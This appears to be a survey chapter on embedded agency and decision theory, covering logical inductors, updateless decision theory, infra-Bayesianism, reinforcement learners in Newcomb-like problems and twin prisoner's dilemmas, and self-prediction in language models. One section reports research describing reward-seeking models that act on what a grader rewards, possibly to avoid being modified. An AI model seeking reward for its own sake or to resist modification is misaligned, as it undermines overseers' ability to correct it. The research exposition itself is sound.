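$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid \pi_{<t})\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr],\qquad \pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\,:\,\ell(\pi_1)\le l}V(\pi_1)$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probabilities of what the world will put on the tape next, $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to one. The agent and the world affect each other through the tape, so there are no separate actions and percepts. The only maximisation is over the designers' choice of a starting program of at most $l$ bits, and the world determines everything after that. AIXI, in contrast, maximises at every future step.

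This corrects AIXI's mistake about the cosmic ray, because $\rho$ includes the chance that a ray changes the tape. A starting program that buys the shield therefore scores higher than an otherwise identical program that does not.

Orseau and Ring also imagine the world as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple local rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and utility is 1 while the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best starting square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. That agent may need to learn about its surroundings in sophisticated ways, but nothing requires it to contain the utility function or a model of itself.

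The distribution $\rho$ can express all four kinds of reflective fact, since it covers the machine, its outputs, damage to it and any copies. But $\rho$ represents the designers' beliefs, which the agent may not share. A program that buys the shield by following a fixed rule scores as well as one that works out why the shield is needed. Orseau and Ring accept this, and expect the best program to deal with self-reference only as far as doing so raises its score. Wyeth and Hutter think the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant object that the model relies on a superintelligent designer who looks at reality from outside.

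Both criticisms seem right about self-knowledge, because Orseau and Ring do not prove that the best program learns any reflective fact. They do show that no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments. For any program, there is an environment that detects it, gives it a reward of 0 forever, and gives every other program a reward of 1.

### Being unsure what one's own program will output

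A robot with a complete listing of its program may still not know whether it will turn left at the next door. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from the ordinary kind. If a computer's output depends on a coin toss, one has to look at the coin to know the output, but if it depends on the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$, one only has to calculate. Whether the robot's program outputs "left" at the next door is also a mathematical fact, which someone with the code and the input could work out without looking at the robot.

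Standard probability theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Every mathematical truth follows from $1+1=2$, so a perfect Bayesian is as sure of the 87,653rd digit as it is that $1+1=2$. If it knows its own code and inputs, it is equally sure of its next action. An agent could instead start with a prior over mathematical claims and update it with each new proof, but Demski and Garrabrant explain that no computable distribution agrees with all the consequences of a rich enough theory. A computable prior therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and the agent's beliefs oscillate like those of the predictor with the coin.

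A logical inductor, the market-based predictor from the discussion of the five-and-ten problem, has to meet a weaker requirement. Each day it gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1, and a share in a sentence pays \$1 if the sentence is true. A theorem prover slowly publishes what it has proved. A *trader* is a program that responds to each day's prices with orders to buy and sell. It exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A trader is efficient if its running time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, and the prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an ordinary computer can produce such prices.

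Suppose a program always turns left, but checking its $n$th decision takes far longer than $n$ days. If the market kept pricing "the $n$th decision is left" at 0.60, a trader could buy one "left" share a day and gain 40 cents each time a proof arrived. Its profit would grow without limit, so the price on day $n$ must approach 1 as $n$ grows, long before the prover reaches the $n$th decision. If instead 30 percent of the decisions are left turns, with no pattern that an efficient trader could use, the price approaches 0.30.

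Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, state that such a market learns any efficiently describable pattern in its own prices. For example, the pattern might be that the day-$n$ price of the $n$th sentence on some list is between 0.2 and 0.3. When the price is clearly inside this range, the market gives a price close to 1 to the sentence stating that it is inside. When the price is clearly outside, the market gives that sentence a price close to 0. The margin needed to count as clearly inside or outside can shrink towards zero over time.

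The market can also price sentences that refer to their own prices. Suppose each day has a sentence that is true exactly if its own price that day is below 0.8. A price near 1 would make the sentence false and a price near 0 would make it true, and the prices converge to 0.8. Whether a given sentence is true then depends on a difference from 0.8 that is too small for the market to predict. The market can settle on a price because each trader's orders must change continuously with the price. If a trader could buy at any price below 0.8 and switch abruptly to selling at 0.8, there might be no price at which the market settled.

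An agent that rewrites its own code also needs some reason to trust its later reasoning. A consistent formal system of sufficient strength cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares showed that self-modifying agents in Orseau and Ring's framework have a different problem if they trust their successors without a basis for that trust. According to *New paper* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their work, such faulty reasoning can let an agent put off an important task forever. Each day the agent leaves a button unpressed because it is sure that its successor will press it.

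Logical inductors have a more modest form of self-trust. If an inductor learns that its later price for a sentence will be above 0.7, it should now price the sentence at about 0.7 or more. This holds only if the information about the later price is slightly imprecise. With exact information, self-referring sentences would be an exception. For example, if a sentence says that its own later price will be below 0.8, an inductor that learns the price will be above 0.8 can conclude that the sentence is false.

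Logical inductors therefore provably learn the reflective facts needed for self-prediction, both about their own prices and about the outputs of a program whose code they have. They can also learn that two programs always give the same output, which is part of what an agent needs to know about a copy of itself. But mathematical sentences do not specify which physical machine runs a program, or what coffee would do to that machine. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest adding sentences about the bits of a webcam image, so that a logical inductor could learn about mathematics and the physical world together, but they leave this to later work.

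The guarantees also apply only in the long run. Someone could set every price to 0 on day 23, and the market would still be a logical inductor. There is no computable bound on when the prices become reliable, so a robot at the door could not determine whether they are reliable yet.

### Choosing what a computation outputs

If an agent's choice is the output of a computation, the same computation may run in many places. In *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, and the closely related *functional decision theory* of Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent evaluates a choice as if it set the computation's output everywhere that computation runs. Such an agent cooperates in the twin prisoner's dilemma because both players' moves are outputs of the same computation. It also takes only one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor ran the agent's program.

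Demski and Garrabrant use a card game to show why an updateless agent chooses its policy before it observes anything. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Bob's payoff rewards honesty, and he understands how Alice reasons.

If Alice draws a low card, she loses nothing by showing it, since Bob then sets $p$ to 0. But if she always shows low cards, a hidden card must be high, so she loses \$1 whenever she draws a high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always sets $p$ to 0.5 and she always loses 25 cents. An updateless Alice therefore hides even a low card. She gives up 25 cents in the game she is actually playing because Bob's beliefs depend on what she would have done with a high card.

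Both theories need an account of *logical counterfactuals*, which concern what would be true if a program gave an output that it does not give. If a program outputs "left" on some input, then "the program outputs 'right' on that input" is a logical falsehood, like $1+1=3$. Logical inductors do not provide such an account. Garrabrant and colleagues note that in 1993 a mathematician could sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, but after the proof, anything followed from that supposition. A logical inductor probably has reasonable conditional beliefs while a question is open, though nobody has proved that it does, and the probability it assigns to a refuted sentence goes to 0. The five-and-ten problem shows how badly an agent can choose when it gets such conditionals wrong.

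Programs that are similar but not identical to the agent cause another difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent's "logical control" should be complete over exact copies of itself and drop off sharply as the correlation with its own behaviour weakens, but they do not know how to calculate this. An updateless agent also needs a great deal of foresight, because it has to compare policies before it has learned anything. With two actions and 100 possible observations, there are about $10^{30}$ deterministic policies. If the agent later thinks of a possibility it could not have imagined earlier, its policy does not cover that possibility.

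These theories express correlation more directly than any other design. They can express embodiment and vulnerability only if the description of the world already specifies where the agent's program runs and what could change it. The standard examples give both that description and the source code, so they show how an agent can use reflective facts but not how it could learn them.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

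Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for agents that cannot describe their world completely. One of its hypotheses can be a set of probability distributions with no weights assigned to them, a situation economists call *Knightian uncertainty*. The agent scores each policy by its expected reward under the distribution in the set that is least favourable to that policy, and picks the highest-scoring one. A hypothesis can therefore be definite about one part of the world and leave the rest open, which makes a grain of truth easier to achieve.

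*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working reinforcement learner of this kind. In one test, two slot machines pay out with probabilities that may change at every step. The agent knows only that the first probability is between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. It always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so even if the first machine paid more for a thousand rounds, because an adversary might be luring it there. Such a cautious rule can stop an agent from learning.

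When an observation rules out a possibility, the agent still counts the value that possibility would have had. If it had probability 0.5 under some distribution and would have been worth 0.8, the agent adds a constant 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to that distribution's score. These constants can affect which distribution is least favourable. They keep the agent's later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start, much as an updateless agent keeps to its policy. With only one distribution, the constants make no difference and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

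For questions about predictors, the most important feature is that the distributions may depend on the agent's policy. Aryal and colleagues test this in a small version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box holds \$1, and the opaque box holds \$10 if the predictor expects the agent to leave the transparent box. The agent's policy is to take only the opaque box with some probability $p$. A predictor with accuracy $\alpha$ reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

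$$q=p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)$$

A perfect predictor thus predicts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent does it, while a predictor with accuracy 0.5 ignores the policy. The agent's expected reward is $10q+(1-p)$. For every gain in $p$, this changes at a rate of $20\alpha-11$, so one-boxing is best when $\alpha$ is above 0.55:

| Predictor accuracy | Always one box | Always both boxes |
|---|---|---|
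| 0.50 | \$5.00 | \$6.00 |
| 0.55 | \$5.50 | \$5.50 |
| 0.75 | \$7.50 | \$3.50 |
| 1.00 | \$10.00 | \$1.00 |

In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the better policy for predictor accuracies from 0.5 to 1, switching policies at 0.55. But Aryal and colleagues gave it the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, and acknowledge that it had nothing to learn. The experiment shows that the agent acts well once it knows that a predictor reads its policy, but does not test whether it could discover this. It also does not distinguish infra-Bayesianism from simpler decision rules. Because the agent fully knew how the problem worked, it had no set of distributions to be cautious about, and an evidential agent would also switch at 0.55.

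The agent did learn in a different experiment, where one of two levers pays \$1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better lever also has some chance of costing \$1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent learns which lever is better but gives no probability to the world being risky. Aryal and colleagues measured regret, the expected shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true world:

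| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 |

Caution helps greatly when the prior is badly wrong, but lowers performance somewhat when the world is safe. An agent faces a similar choice when it is too dangerous to test which injuries would disable it. In this experiment, however, the danger was in the lever, not in the agent's own machinery.

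### Finding oneself in a description of physics

The Newcomb agent was told where it stood in relation to the predictor. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel want an agent to work this out from a physical description of the world. The laws of physics do not single out any observer, so to predict what a robot's camera will show, a hypothesis needs *bridge rules* that translate physical quantities into pixel values and the robot's actions into motor signals. These rules take extra bits to write down.

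Solomonoff induction needs so little data that it can tolerate the extra bits, but practical agents may not be able to. To find an $n$-bit password by trial, an agent needs on the order of $2^n$ attempts, so 20 bits can require about a million. Kosoy and Appel therefore drop the bridge rules. Each of their hypotheses jointly describes physical states and the outputs of programs. They then use an operation they call the *bridge transform* to derive which computations the universe runs. The agent locates itself by finding the inputs on which the universe executes the agent's source code.

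For example, suppose the agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether a program outputs "left" or "right". On one hypothesis, the light on the grey computer is green if the output is "left" and red if it is "right". Seeing a green light would then rule out "right", so the universe counts as running the program. On another hypothesis, either colour can occur with either output, so the light rules out neither output and the universe may not be running the program.

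The test would fail if the agent already knew that the program outputs "left", because "right" would then be impossible on both hypotheses, whatever the light did. For the same reason, the universe always counts as running "2 + 2". Kosoy and Appel find that with ordinary probability distributions nearly every program seems to be running all the time, which is why they need Knightian uncertainty. The test also can't identify which box runs the program, only that the universe runs it, since a light that merely displays decisions would pass too.

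Physicalist hypotheses can express embodiment, at least in this sense, and also correlation, since the universe may execute the same source code in several places. They can express vulnerability, because the machine no longer executes that code after a crash or an edit to its memory. Self-prediction is more restricted, because the agent must keep Knightian uncertainty about its own future behaviour to make sense of the alternatives to what it will do. Like the rule of playing chicken with the universe, this requirement protects the agent's choices by limiting what it knows about them. Kosoy and Appel define what all these beliefs mean, but do not show that an agent would learn them from experience. In a retrospective a year after publication, they reported little progress on the framework's open problems and no new flaws.

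The framework also restricts the preferences an agent can have. Under its *monotonicity principle*, the universe running more computations can never make an outcome worse. Suppose a selfish agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Seeing both must be at least as good as seeing either one, and seeing neither must be the worst outcome, however unpleasant the rooms are. AIXI seeks death if its designers make every reward negative, but for a selfish physicalist agent nothing can be worse than death, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse overall. This conflicts with many people's belief that some lives are worse than no life. The retrospective calls this conflict the strongest objection to the theory, and every known way around it requires accepting some strange philosophical claim.

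## What trial-and-error training teaches about copies and predictors

A physicalist agent starts with its own source code and works out whether the universe runs it. Model-free learners don't reason this way. They choose mostly by estimates of how much reward each action has brought. They may still meet copies of themselves, or people who can predict them, and this affects what they learn.

### A table of values

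Q-learning is a standard method of this type. For every state $s$ (the situation the agent is in) and action $a$, the learner stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. When it takes action $a$, receives reward $r$ and finds itself in a new state $s'$, it changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Bigl(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Bigr)$$

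The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far the estimate moves towards the latest result. If the old estimate is 2, the learning rate is 0.1, and the action yields a reward of 4 with no later rewards, the new estimate is $0.9\times 2+0.1\times 4=2.2$. If $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimate approaches the average reward.

The learner also needs a rule for choosing actions. An $\varepsilon$-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it explores at random. A softmax learner gives every action some probability, higher for higher estimates, and a "temperature" controls how strongly the estimates affect these probabilities. As the temperature falls, the learner chooses the action with the highest estimate more often, but it can still mix two actions whose estimates are almost equal.

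### Environments that respond to the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what reinforcement learners do when rewards depend on the policy as well as on the action. In one example, a self-driving car decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen and treat it the same either way, so careful driving probably looks better in the data. But if many such cars are on the road and people know that they always drive carefully, other drivers cut in front of them, which makes journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit.

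Their version of Newcomb's problem has a predictor who knows the probability $p$ with which the agent takes one box, but not what it will do on a given occasion. The closed box holds 10 with probability $p$ and is otherwise empty, while the open box always holds 5. The average payoffs are

$$\text{one box: } 10p\qquad\quad\text{both boxes: } 10p+5\qquad\quad\text{whole policy: } 5+5p$$

The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But for any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one.

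Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, which takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. The theorem has two conditions. In the long run, the learner must take only the actions with the highest estimated values, and if its policy converges, its estimates must approach the true averages under that policy. Q-learning meets the second condition if the learner tries every action infinitely often, uses suitable learning rates, and faces an environment whose response varies continuously with the policy.

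To see why the theorem holds, suppose the learner had settled on taking one box. It would earn 10 each time it did so, and 15 on the rare occasions when it randomly took both. Its estimates of what each choice earns would approach these figures, and it would switch to taking both. The only policy it can settle on is taking both boxes, which earns 5.

A learner that stops exploring has to meet only a weaker condition, which is that the actions it still takes yield equal rewards. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition. Such a learner might take one box forever and get a reward of 10, because it no longer gathers the evidence that would lead it to switch and end up with 5.

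A twin whose moves come from the same policy is also an environment of this kind. In a symmetric game against such a twin, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it. In the prisoner's dilemma, only defection is ratifiable. Other games have several ratifiable policies. If both players get 2 for choosing $a$ together, 1 for choosing $b$ together and nothing otherwise, then always choosing $a$, always choosing $b$, and choosing $a$ with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable. A learner that settles on $b$ gets almost no reward when it occasionally tries $a$, although a policy of always choosing $a$ would double its reward.

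### Learners that never settle

Every environment with a continuous response has at least one ratifiable policy, by the same fixed-point theorem that guarantees that reflective oracles exist. But a learner may be unable to reach such a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveller must be in either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and meeting Death there is fatal. Death has already picked a city based on a prediction of the traveller's policy. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death chooses each city with the same probability as the traveller does, and the traveller gets 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting him.

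The only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average. An $\varepsilon$-greedy learner cannot adopt it, because it always chooses one city more often than the other. If it goes to Damascus 90 percent of the time, Damascus pays 1 on average and Aleppo pays 9. It eventually switches to choosing Aleppo more often, and the payoffs reverse. It averages $0.9\times 1+0.1\times 9=1.8$, and less if it explores less.

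Softmax learners do better here. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo still pays 5, the only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, which is again the best policy. Bell and colleagues ran thousands of simulations of this variant and found that a softmax learner reliably reached this policy if its temperature fell slowly enough. They also constructed a game with three actions in which a softmax learner never settles on the only ratifiable policy, an even mix, however slowly its temperature falls. Whenever the learner gets close to the even mix, the payoffs push it away.

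A simpler game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, may have the same effect. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent plays each move as often as the learner does. Always playing rock scores 0, since the opponent does the same. But when the learner occasionally tries paper, it beats the opponent's rock, so the learner moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. The only ratifiable policy, an even mix, scores −3 on average. In simulations, $\varepsilon$-greedy learners took longer and longer to complete each cycle, so even the overall share of each move did not appear to settle. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of learner converges in this game, but have not proved it.

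### Two copies that explore

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows most clearly what a table of values misses. Suppose two robots share one policy and play for the payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 0. Each normally defects, but on 5 percent of rounds it picks a move at random, independently of the other. Half of these random moves are cooperation, so each robot cooperates with probability 0.025. The average payoffs are

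$$\text{cooperate: } 3\times 0.025=0.075\qquad\quad\text{defect: } 4\times 0.025+1\times 0.975=1.075$$

The data favour defection by one point, although the policies are identical. If the robots normally cooperate and explore in the same way, the gap is the same:

| Shared habit | Average after cooperating | Average after defecting | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly defect | 0.075 | 1.075 | 1.05 |
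| Mostly cooperate | 2.925 | 3.925 | 2.95 |

Robots that start out cooperating will therefore learn to defect, and their income will fall from 2.95 to 1.05 per round. Each comparison they make is accurate, because a random defection is unrelated to the twin's move. Their income falls later, when the higher estimate for defection changes the policy that both robots follow.

The robots' history contains evidence of this loss, since the payoffs of both actions fall as defection becomes more common. A learner that kept track of its own past habits could notice the pattern and infer that its opponent's behaviour follows its own. A Q-table can't record the pattern because it stores only one number per action, and both numbers go down.

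The result changes if the copies share a source of random numbers, because they then always make the same move. Cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1, so the same update rule teaches them to cooperate. If the copies use a common draw for the whole move with probability $\rho$ and otherwise draw independently, cooperating is better when $\rho$ is above one third, the same threshold as for $s$, the probability that the other player is a copy.

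The robots can learn to cooperate even if they only explore on the same rounds and choose their random moves separately. A robot that normally defects cooperates only when it is exploring. Its twin is then exploring too and cooperates half the time, so cooperation earns 1.5 on average. Defection usually happens on ordinary rounds, when the twin also defects, and earns about 1.04. The robots therefore move towards cooperation. Once they normally cooperate, they defect only when exploring, so defection earns 2.5 while cooperation earns 2.96, and they keep cooperating. Whether two identical learners end up cooperating can therefore depend on a detail of the random number generator.

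### Why reward training may favour causal reasoning

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in a post that reward-seekers will probably behave as causal decision theory (CDT) recommends. OpenAI describes a reward-seeker on its alignment blog as a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model may want approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis about trained AI, because the goal is simple and requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends.

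A commenter on the post restates its argument about training as follows. Once the policy is fixed, the training process draws each action at random, so the action is not correlated with anything already in the environment. Any difference in reward between two actions must then come from their effects. Training reinforces the actions with better effects, which are the ones CDT recommends.

*When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (2025) gives a more general condition for this. If the learner can see everything that the policy behind its data used to choose actions, as when an agent learns online from its own behaviour, the conditional probabilities in the data are also causal ones. They may not be if the data come from someone who saw more, such as the operator with a hint about the lamp. The two robots' shared random numbers also violate the condition, because they influence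 both moves and neither robot's table includes them.

Commenters on Redwood Research's post raised this case of shared randomness as an exception, while granting that it does not resemble normal training. One commenter proposed another exception, in which an imperfect twin follows the agent's policy with probability $w$ and otherwise tosses a coin. As with $s$, always cooperating then earns more than always defecting when $w$ is above one third. If the agent plays many variants with different values of $w$ and is very sure of its choice in each, it receives the most reward in the variants where it cooperates. The commenter suggested that training might then strengthen cooperation, unless the designers subtract a baseline.

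*Policy-gradient* methods, which many developers use to train language models, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. They subtract a baseline, often the average reward, from each sampled action's reward and change the action's probability in proportion to the difference, so that only better-than-average actions become more likely.

Suppose an agent and its exact twin each cooperate with probability 0.99, and a single number controls this probability. Each cooperation earns 2.97 and pushes the number up by $0.01\times 2.97$, or about 0.03. Each defection earns 3.97 and pushes it down by $0.99\times 3.97$, or about 3.93. Over 100 rounds with one defection, the total push is −0.99. Subtracting a baseline equal to the average reward, 2.98, makes the push from each cooperation much smaller but leaves the total at −0.99. Training without the baseline therefore still makes cooperation less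 likely on average. But it makes cooperation more likely for as long as no defection occurs, which could be a long time for an agent as confident as the commenter imagines.

The argument is harder to extend to behaviour after training. One commenter imagines a reward-seeker that understands its situation and follows functional decision theory. It might reason that its actions provide no evidence about the environment during training, but will once it is in use. In tasks without copies or predictors, this model would take the same actions as one that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and earn the same reward. Training would therefore favour CDT only to the extent that it included situations where the two theories lead to different actions.

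Such situations can arise when developers train several copies of a model together. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, for example, the training scored each sampled answer against the others in its group, then reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average. A cooperating answer can never score above that average.

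### Repeating what has worked

An equally simple argument supports the opposite conclusion. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, observes that nobody can test counterfactuals, since one never sees what the other choice would have brought. An agent can still apply the *law of effect* by choosing, in each Newcomb-like problem, whatever action was followed by high rewards in similar problems. Oesterheld shows that this procedure results in EDT, and describes the proof as trivial. The average reward that followed an action is an estimate of the expected reward conditional on that action, which is what EDT maximises.

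Q-learning also averages the rewards that followed each action, and it reaches a different result from the law of effect only when the setting differs in one of two respects. One is whether the predictor responds to the act or to the policy. Suppose a predictor is right about each act 90 percent of the time, even when the act is chosen at random. With the payoffs of Bell and colleagues, taking one box earns $0.9\times 10=9$ on average, and taking both earns $5+0.1\times 10=6$, so a Q-learner learns to take one box. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They consider their own version, where the predictor responds to the policy, more realistic for AI, because a program can randomise, and someone with its source code can then know the probability of each action but not which one it will take.

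The other respect is what the learner assigns values to. Bell and colleagues note that earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems, including Oesterheld's, mostly has the learner assign values directly to policies or whatever else the agent chooses. Such a learner could follow one policy for a thousand rounds, then the other, and keep whichever earned more. It would find that one-boxing earns about 10 a round and two-boxing about 5. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, it would find that cooperating earns 2.95 and defecting 1.05, so it would cooperate.

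| The predictor responds to | The learner values | It learns to take |
|---|---|---|
| Each act, random choices included | Acts | One box |
| The policy | Acts | Both boxes |
| The policy | Policies | One box |

In the middle row, EDT and CDT give the two acts the same values, so the row does not really test one theory against the other. The values match because, once an evidential agent knows its own policy, an act drawn at random from that policy gives it no further evidence about what the predictor did. The theories disagree about which policy to have, but a learner that values only acts does not compare policies.

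Current training mostly resembles the middle row, because it samples outputs independently and assigns credit to the output. This supports Redwood Research's conclusion for behaviour in training, at least where the other players' draws are independent. Bell and colleagues mention recent methods that learn to predict expected reward as a function of the whole policy. These would in principle avoid the problem, but Bell and colleagues do not know how practical they are.

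Rewards often come from an overseer rather than directly from the world. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019), a reward-maximiser's behaviour depends on the overseer's decision theory as well as its own. For example, in Newcomb's problem, an overseer who rewards the choice before anyone opens the boxes has to use an expected value. If the overseer calculates that value using EDT, one-boxing gets the higher reward, so even an agent that follows CDT would take one box.

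### Environments that simulate the agent

An environment with a predictor that reads the agent's policy is one example of an *extended environment*. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) define this term in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* as an environment that takes the agent itself as an input along with the history. Such an environment can run a copy of the agent on a history that never happened and base the reward on what the copy does. They argue that an agent can do well across many extended environments only if it takes its own hypothetical behaviour into account, since otherwise many of the rewards will look random. They therefore propose an agent's average score across such environments as a measure of self-reflection, and published a library of 25 equally weighted environments.

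In Tempting Button, the agent moves through rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. In a room with a button, the agent gets a reward of 1 for pressing it and -1 for not pressing it. In a room without a button, the agent's action doesn't affect its reward. Instead, the environment simulates what the agent would have done if there had been a button, and gives -1 if it would have pressed it and 1 if it would not. An agent that always presses averages $0.25-0.75=-0.5$ per step, and one that never presses averages 0.5.

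Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learners for 100,000 steps each, with five repetitions. Q is a table of values, DQN estimates the values with a neural network, and A2C and PPO are policy-gradient methods. An agent that would press a button with probability $p$ averages $0.5-p$, so the scores also reveal roughly how often the learners pressed:

| Learner | Average reward per step | Implied rate of pressing |
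|---|---|---|
| Q | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | 99.8% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

All four did worse than an agent that tosses a coin, which would average 0. The theorem about ratifiable policies explains why. In a room with a button, pressing earns 2 more than not pressing, whatever the policy. The penalty arrives in other rooms, where the learner attributes it to actions that didn't cause it.

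Other environments in the library test different reflective facts. One tests self-prediction directly by showing the agent coded statements such as "if this observation were 0, you would take action 1" and rewarding it for judging them correctly. Another rewards the agent for behaving as if it had a particular learning rate. A third compares each action with what the agent would have done if all its past rewards had been zero, and rewards the agent when the two match. The agent would have to learn from its rewards to ignore them, so it is not obvious whether it could succeed.

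A low score shows that an agent does not use certain facts about itself, but a high score in any one environment is weak evidence that it does. A program that never presses anything gets the maximum score in Tempting Button without any knowledge of itself. Averaging over many environments makes such lucky matches less likely, but they are still possible with 25 simple, equally weighted environments, and Alexander and colleagues present the library only as a proof of concept. In their experiments, a simple transformation of agents seemed to increase self-reflection.

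### A universal agent without a world model

The learners in these experiments use simple tables or networks of limited size. *A Model-Free Universal AI* describes a model-free agent, AIQI, whose predictor is as powerful as AIXI's. AIQI applies universal induction to its own returns, the discounted totals of future rewards. It uses the history so far to predict the return of each available action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. On a small share $\tau$ of steps, it picks at random. It never simulates the environment or plans ahead.

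An agent learns an action's return only many steps later, after the rewards have come in. AIQI therefore records completed returns at regular intervals and trains a separate predictor for each position in the interval. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent should eventually come within 0.1 of the best possible value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem's conditions then require returns that cover about 917 steps, an interval of about 1,307 steps, and random choices on at most one step in 10,000.

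With suitable settings of this kind, AIQI's value comes within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value and stays there, with probability one. The one substantial assumption is a grain of truth, meaning that the predictor's hypothesis class must contain the true distribution of returns. A return depends on what the agent does next, so this distribution depends on AIQI's own policy, which in turn depends on its predictor. The hypotheses must therefore include the consequences of AIQI's own future behaviour, even though it has no explicit self-model. AIXI needs no such condition, because it takes a maximum over its later actions. A reflective oracle again supplies a class that meets this condition for AIQI.

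With the same proof technique, the theorem about Self-AIXI no longer needs the assumption that the agent's policy is "sensible off-policy", provided the agent occasionally takes a random action. The excellent swimmer who stayed on its island would sometimes jump in at random, swim, and so learn what it does in the water. But the theorem compares the agent's value with the best value achievable from the same history. If a random action does permanent damage, the best achievable value falls too, and the agent still counts as optimal.

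AIQI also depends more than AIXI on whose behaviour produced its data. If it learns from another policy's record, it predicts the returns that followed when that policy made the later choices. Given the record of someone who always sank after jumping into water, it would expect to drown if it jumped, even if it could swim. The paper proves that AIQI can fail to become optimal from another policy's record in cases where AIXI succeeds.

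The theorem also doesn't settle how AIQI should treat copies and predictors. It defines the best achievable value by varying the policy while holding the environment fixed, so that value excludes any benefit a policy gets from changing what a predictor expects. When several AIQI agents meet the theorem's conditions, they approach an approximate Nash equilibrium. Two such agents that explore independently and care only about the current round of the prisoner's dilemma would therefore learn to defect, as the two robots with their tables do.

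## Self-knowledge and cooperation with copies in language models

A language model can read in its instructions that the other player is a copy, whereas a robot with a table of values can learn about its twin only by playing against it. Developers first train a language model, which is a large neural network, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and then train it further on reward. Before reward training begins, the network has processed a great deal of writing about prisoner's dilemmas, decision theories and other language models.

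### One network for actions and percepts

A language model gives probabilities to every token in a conversation, whether the user or the model produces it, so it predicts its own actions, which AIXI never does. Meulemans and colleagues compare these predictions to those of the mixture $\rho$ in their theory, which also predicts actions and percepts together. They add that a network trained on records of agents that predict each other can make a prediction without following an endless chain of "I predict that you predict". Writing out its reasoning first gives the network more computation but no new observations.

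Because a language model predicts its own words, text about the model can change what it does. Suppose AIXI reads in a note that it always turns left. The note may change its forecasts of later percepts, but AIXI doesn't assign probabilities to its own actions, so it has no probability of turning left for the note to raise. A language model that has only been pretrained draws its words from the same probabilities it uses to predict them. Reading the note may therefore make it more likely to turn left, which would help make the note true.

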